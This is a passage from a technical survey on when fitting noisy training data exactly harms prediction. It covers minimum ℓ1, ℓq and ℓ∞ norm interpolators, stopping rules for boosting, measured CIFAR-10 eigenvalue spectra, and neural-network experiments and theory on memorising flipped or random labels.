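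A norm between the two can do better than either. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, study the ℓ_q norm, (Σ|θ_i|^q)^(1/q), for q between 1 and 2. With isotropic Gaussian inputs, one nonzero coefficient and fixed noise, they find an excess risk of order p^(2q−2)/n^q + n/p, up to logarithmic factors. The first part comes from shrinking the signal and the second from fitting noise. For p = n², this gives:

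| Norm minimised | Order of the excess risk |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1/ln n |
| ℓ_1.1 | n^(−0.7) |
| ℓ_1.25 | n^(−0.25) |
| ℓ2 | constant |
| Best possible method, without interpolating | (ln n)/n |

No interpolator can do better than order n/p here. The improvement over ℓ1 may require a large sample, because the constant in the upper bound grows exponentially in q/(q−1), which is 11 for q = 1.1. But in experiments with synthetic and real data, Donhauser and colleagues found that intermediate norms gave better predictions than ℓ1 and ℓ2.

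### Boosting and when to stop it

Minimum-ℓ1 interpolation is also connected to ℓ2-boosting, which repeatedly finds the feature in a fixed set that is most correlated with the current residuals and increases its coefficient slightly. Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ_2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, rely on earlier work for the claim that boosting with infinitely small steps converges to the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator. For isotropic features and pure noise, they obtain a variance of order σ²/log(p/n), in agreement with Wang and colleagues. They get the same order for a spiked spectrum with a flat tail and all the signal in the head, where Euclidean interpolation has a variance of order n/p. Adding weak directions therefore still reduces boosting's variance, but only logarithmically.

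Su and colleagues propose to stop instead when the largest correlation between a feature and the residuals, max_j |Σ_i x_ij(y_i − x_i·θ)|/n, falls to

2σ√(2c·ln(p)/n), for some c > 1.

Correlations with pure noise rarely exceed half this level. The rule requires σ or an estimate of σ, although they call it tuning-free. If the stopped solution's ℓ1 norm is at most a constant multiple of that of θ*, its squared error is of order σ‖θ*‖_1·√(ln(p)/n), which is minimax optimal for signals of bounded ℓ1 norm. They do not prove that the norm condition holds, and the guarantee covers only the error at the training inputs.

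The rule can also stop too soon. With n = 400, p = 20,000, σ = 1, c = 1.5 and a single true coefficient of 1, the threshold is 0.545. Boosting therefore stops when that coefficient has reached about 0.455, and the excess risk is about 0.30. Continuing to interpolation would give an excess risk of about 0.26, and a threshold of 0.25 would give about 0.06. With ten times as many examples and features, the rule's excess risk falls to about 0.04, while the interpolator's is still 0.26.

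### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The results for ℓ1 and ℓ_q above all assume Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) instead assumes inputs with independent subgaussian coordinates. Part of the motivation is that optimizers such as Adam, which is widely used for neural networks, favour solutions with a small ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute coefficient) in some settings.

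Suppose the signal lies in a few strong coordinates and there are m weak ones, each with variance v. Barzilai and Shamir first ask how large a norm the weak coordinates need to fit the residuals left by the strong ones. The answer depends on each weak coordinate through a weighted sum over the n training examples, which is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. For any ℓ_q norm with q > 1, the required norm is then approximately proportional to the Euclidean length of the residuals. The interpolator's strong coefficients are therefore close to those of least squares.

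For the Euclidean norm, this argument shows that overfitting is benign when vm ≪ n ≪ m, which matches the original theorem. For the ℓ∞ norm, the condition is vm² ≪ n ≪ m. The linear worked example, with v = 0.001, m = 9,999 and n = 100, satisfies the first condition but badly violates the second. In that example, the ℓ∞ interpolator can fit every label with coefficients of about 0.05, so it shrinks a strong coefficient of 1 to about that size. For q close to 1, the theorem requires m to be much larger than n^(q/(2(q−1))), which is n^5.5 when q = 1.1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Donhauser and colleagues' fast rates for Gaussian inputs apply when p is below that power of n.

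The argument fails at q = 1, and Barzilai and Shamir prove that the conclusion can fail too. Suppose every coordinate is plus or minus a constant with equal probability, and p exceeds 2n·2^n. Every possible pattern of signs then very probably appears among the weak coordinates, and the ℓ1 norm needed to fit the residuals depends only on the largest one. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm therefore favors a strong coefficient that makes the largest residual small, and a few extreme noise values can distort that coefficient. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ²·ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, although ℓ1 interpolation would be benign for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance.

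That lower bound does not reach σ² until n is above 8,000, when p would have more than 2,400 digits. The error may behave differently at realistic sizes. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with 400 examples and inputs of ±1, the error of ℓ1 interpolation stayed close to σ²/ln(p/n), as it does for Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting with non-Gaussian data, and attributes the interpolator's success to a hidden estimator inside it that behaves like a regularised one. Barzilai and Shamir's example shows that harmless interpolation cannot extend to every ℓ1 problem with well-behaved inputs, although the 2026 paper calls it universal.

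## What measured spectra and neural network experiments show

Most of the theorems so far depend on how fast the eigenvalues fall. In image data they fall roughly like a power law with an exponent a little above 1, which would mean that interpolation adds a modest amount of test error that persists as the sample grows. But the measurements cover mainly the larger eigenvalues, and the predicted extra error depends heavily on the smaller ones. Experiments on neural networks measure the extra error directly, with mixed results.

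### Measured eigenvalues

Three fits to CIFAR-10 give the exponents below. The last column is the excess risk (a − 1)σ² that the risk formula predicts for an interpolator on an exact power law.

| Features | Fitted exponent a | Predicted excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1.29 | 0.29σ² |
| Gaussian kernel | 1.16 | 0.16σ² |
| Polynomial kernel of degree 5 | 1.51 | 0.51σ² |

The pixel exponent comes from *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), which uses all 60,000 images but fits only the first 100 eigenvalues. The kernel exponents come from *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022), which uses 10,000 images and fits the part of the curve that looks like a power law. On the same images, changing the kernel triples the predicted increase in error from overfitting.

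The same 2022 paper estimates the source exponent r at 0.10 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.07 for the polynomial one. Both are far below the 1/2 that a finite kernel norm requires, so the labels contain much signal in directions with small kernel eigenvalues. With a = 1.16 and r = 0.10, the best possible excess risk falls only like n^(−0.19), so a thousand times more data would reduce it by less than a factor of four, even with ideal stopping.

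Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, see no firm reason to expect a power law in real data. Yet for several datasets and kernels, the exponents they estimated from the data predicted the learning curves well. They did not fit the exponents to those curves, which makes the agreement more convincing. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) instead infers the source exponent from how fast the test error falls, which assumes the theory is correct.

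Cheng studied the 2,048 features that the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 computes for each CIFAR-10 image. Their sample eigenvalues resembled those of Gaussian data with the fixed spectrum i^(−1.2) much more closely than those of isotropic data with four examples per dimension, nearly all of whose nonzero sample eigenvalues lie within a ninefold range. The comparison is good evidence against isotropic data as a model of such features, but it does little to distinguish one decaying spectrum from another.

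### Why the far tail is hard to see

*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) points out that the sample covariance of n inputs with D features has at most min(n, D) nonzero eigenvalues. The sample therefore cannot show the individual population eigenvalues beyond the n-th. It does show their sum, because this tail raises all the sample eigenvalues by about the implicit ridge, but it does not show how many directions share that sum.

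When the eigenvalues fall slowly, much of the sum of the eigenvalues beyond the n-th comes from those far beyond it. With λ_i = i^(−1.2), the eigenvalues beyond the 10n-th contribute 63% of this sum, and those beyond the 100n-th contribute 40%.

For raw pixels, the predicted variance depends heavily on where the spectrum ends. An infinite power law with a = 1.29 gives the interpolator a variance of 0.29σ². But an image has only 3,072 pixel values, so its spectrum must end at the 3,072nd eigenvalue. If the same power law stops there, the formula gives about 0.95σ² at n = 1,000, even though the two spectra agree on every eigenvalue that can be measured from the pixels.

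A fitted exponent can also put a kernel in the wrong class. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic in fixed dimension by the formula, but its eigenvalues fall like i^(−1.16) over the range measurable from 10,000 images, which suggests that interpolation adds only a small, bounded error. The critical spectrum 1/(i(1 + ln i)²) makes interpolation benign, but it falls on average like i^(−1.30) between its 100th and 1,000th eigenvalues, so someone who measured only that range would call it tempered.

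More data improve estimates of the leading eigenvalues. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, found that the eigenvalues of kernel matrices on MNIST and CIFAR-10 converge as the sample grows. At the current sample size, held-out data give the test error directly, so the spectrum isn't needed. It would be useful for predicting the test error with ten or a hundred times more data, but that prediction depends on the part of the spectrum that nobody has measured.

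### Networks trained on flipped labels

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues trained neural networks on images with a share of the labels flipped, then measured their errors on correctly labelled test images. They repeated this at several sample sizes to see whether the harm from the flipped labels went away with more data.

The experiments with a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, used CIFAR-10 reduced to two classes, animals and vehicles, with 5,000 to 40,000 training images. When the network was trained to interpolation, the curve of its test error against the fraction of flipped labels stopped falling as n grew. The curve was close to a straight line of slope one, so flipping another 10% of the labels added about 10 percentage points to the test error. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same slope because it copies a single noisy label. The full ten-class CIFAR-10 gave similar results,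 with up to 50,000 images and up to 90% wrong labels.

Mallinar and colleagues compared interpolation with early stopping on photographs of house numbers, using only the digits 0 and 1. They trained networks on 9,000 to 70,000 images with up to 40% of the labels flipped, and used cross-validation to choose when to stop. As the training set grew, the test error of the early-stopped networks approached zero, even with many flipped labels. The test error of the interpolating networks, plotted against the fraction of flipped labels, again settled near a straight line. The researchers called the first behaviour benign, although the early-stopped networks do not interpolate, and the second tempered.

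In one regression experiment, a small fully connected network was trained to learn the constant 1 from labels with noise variance 1. By time t ≈ 3, its test error was almost the best possible. Around t = 4, the training error fell below the noise variance, and the test error then rose until it levelled off.

Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were of moderate size at most and that other tasks might give benign or catastrophic results.

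### Random labels on automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová obtained a different result in 2026. Their training set had 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles labelled cat or dog at random. They tested on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and used models with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per example.

One model kept its convolutional features fixed at random values and trained only the final linear layer. It got worse late in training, as did a two-layer convolutional network. The larger versions of the networks with four or more layers hardly got worse. Their test error was lowest after they had fit every automobile's random label, and it stayed close to that level for the rest of the 1,500 passes through the data.

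The result held under many changes to the training. With cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss, for two classes) and randomly cropped and mirrored images, five deep architectures reached a plateau and stayed there, in most cases for 2,000 passes. For one residual network, the researchers also varied the share of random labels up to 80% and the number of images from 1,536 to 9,216. These changes raised or lowered the plateau, but the error never rose much after the network memorised the random labels.

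These networks did not strictly interpolate the training data. Under squared error, their outputs had the correct sign for every random label by the end of training, but the training loss was still positive and mostly still falling. The experiments therefore show that memorising random labels did little harm, but not what an exact fit would do.

### How far the two sets of findings conflict

The disagreement is partly due to different criteria. Mallinar and colleagues test for consistency, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compare points within a single training run. A network can be inconsistent even if its test error hardly rises late in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found a similar difference with Gaussian kernels on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images. For some length scales, the test error hardly rose towards the end of training, but those kernels did not necessarily have the lowest error.

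The kind of noise also matters. A network can learn arbitrary labels for automobiles without changing its predictions for cats and dogs, if it can tell automobiles from animals. A flipped label on a cat is harder to isolate, because new cats resemble it. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this harder case by giving the random labels to 1,400 extra cats and dogs. With squared error, the larger deep networks still had their lowest error after memorising all the labels. Their error later rose less than that of the shallow models, though the rise was visible for some architectures. With cross-entropy, performance stayed close to its best. Half of the random labels are correct by chance, so only about 10% of the training labels were wrong, compared with up to 40% in the house-number experiment.

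Sample size and task difficulty are more plausible explanations for the difference than network size. The Wide ResNet that Mallinar and colleagues used is large even relative to 70,000 images, with about 36 million parameters, or more than 500 per image. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so with enough images an early-stopped network makes almost no mistakes, and any harm from memorising is easy to see. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart, and with a few thousand images even the best-stopped network makes many errors unrelated to noise.

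The house-number result is still a counterexample to the broad claim that large, deep networks never benefit from early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová present their claim as an empirical hypothesis about image classification, and a good test would be to repeat their experiment on the house-number dataset with 40% of the labels flipped.

### Shallow networks that learn features

Early theory of stopping in neural networks stayed close to kernel regression. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) relies on the weights staying near their starting values. Two analyses from 2025 let the features change, and in both the network gets worse if training continues long enough.

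Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, study a two-layer convolutional network trained with logistic loss. Each input has two patches, one containing a fixed signal whose sign gives the class and the other containing only noise. The network first learns mainly the signal, and it assigns both correctly labelled and mislabelled examples to their true class. Stopping at this point gives a test error of at most e^(−d/(Cn)), where d is the patch dimension, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. This bound is tiny because they assume that d is at least of order n². Later, the network memorises the noise patches of many mislabelled examples, and the test error ends at no less than half the smaller of the two classes' label-flip rates. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, the final test error is at least 10%.

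The lower bound depends on an unusual test distribution, in which each test input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, plus fresh noise. If that example was mislabelled, the memorised label contradicts the new input's class about half the time. Han and colleagues intend the reused patches to represent spurious features, such as backgrounds that appear in both training and test images. If the noise were entirely fresh, a new patch would be nearly orthogonal to all the memorised ones, as in benign overfitting, and the bound's argument would no longer apply.

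Montanari and Urbani (2025) need no such reuse. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, they follow a network with m hidden neurons trained by gradient flow on squared error. The label is a nonlinear function of a single direction of the input, plus noise, and the ratio n/(md) stays fixed. If the output weights start small, training has three stages:

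- up to times of order 1, the neurons turn towards the informative direction, and training and test error fall together;
- until times of order m, the test error stays roughly constant;
- after that, the output weights grow until the network can fit the noise, the training error goes to zero, and the test error rises.

In the last stage, the neurons lose their alignment with the informative direction, a process Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". The final test error matches that of a kernel method that never learned the direction.

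Most of this analysis uses a method from statistical physics and replaces the network's errors with a Gaussian approximation, though simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with it. The rigorous result is weaker, showing only that the gap between training and test error stays small while the training time t is much less than m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, that limit is of order 10, while overfitting is predicted to begin at a time of order 10,000.

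The 2026 image experiments trained networks for a fixed number of passes through the data. If larger networks overfit later, as predicted, a large network might seem unharmed only because training ended too soon. The networks had already memorised the random labels, which is evidence against this explanation, but their training loss was still falling, so longer training could still make them worse. Both theories concern two-layer networks, and the two-layer network in those experiments did get worse.

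### What a fixed-kernel theorem can say about a network

The theorems for kernel regression assume that the features do not depend on the training labels. When a network adjusts its features to fit the labels, its predictions are not linear in those labels, so the usual formulas for bias and variance do not apply.

A network's features can change a great deal during training. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) compares a network's kernels before and after training on synthetic labels. A few very large eigenvalues appeared during training, and the top two eigenvectors of one trained kernel accounted for 96% of the variance of the training labels. A spectrum measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the trained network. If the spectrum is measured after training on the same examples, noise may be mistaken for signal, because the features have also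 adapted to the noise in the labels.

Fixed-kernel theorems apply when the features are fixed and the theorems' other assumptions hold. The features are fixed in very wide networks whose weights hardly move, in the fixed-feature model from the automobile experiment, and when a linear layer is trained on new data using the features of an already trained network. In the last case, the relevant spectra are those like the one Cheng measured.

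For other networks, a kernel theorem can show only that a behaviour is possible. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that some kernels can fit random labels without losing accuracy, and the training curves of these kernels resemble those of the deep networks they study. They do not claim that the networks learn such a kernel, and they leave open how training could produce one. In Montanari and Urbani's model, a kernel method correctly predicts the test error at the end of training, but the network does much better than that kernel before overfitting sets in.
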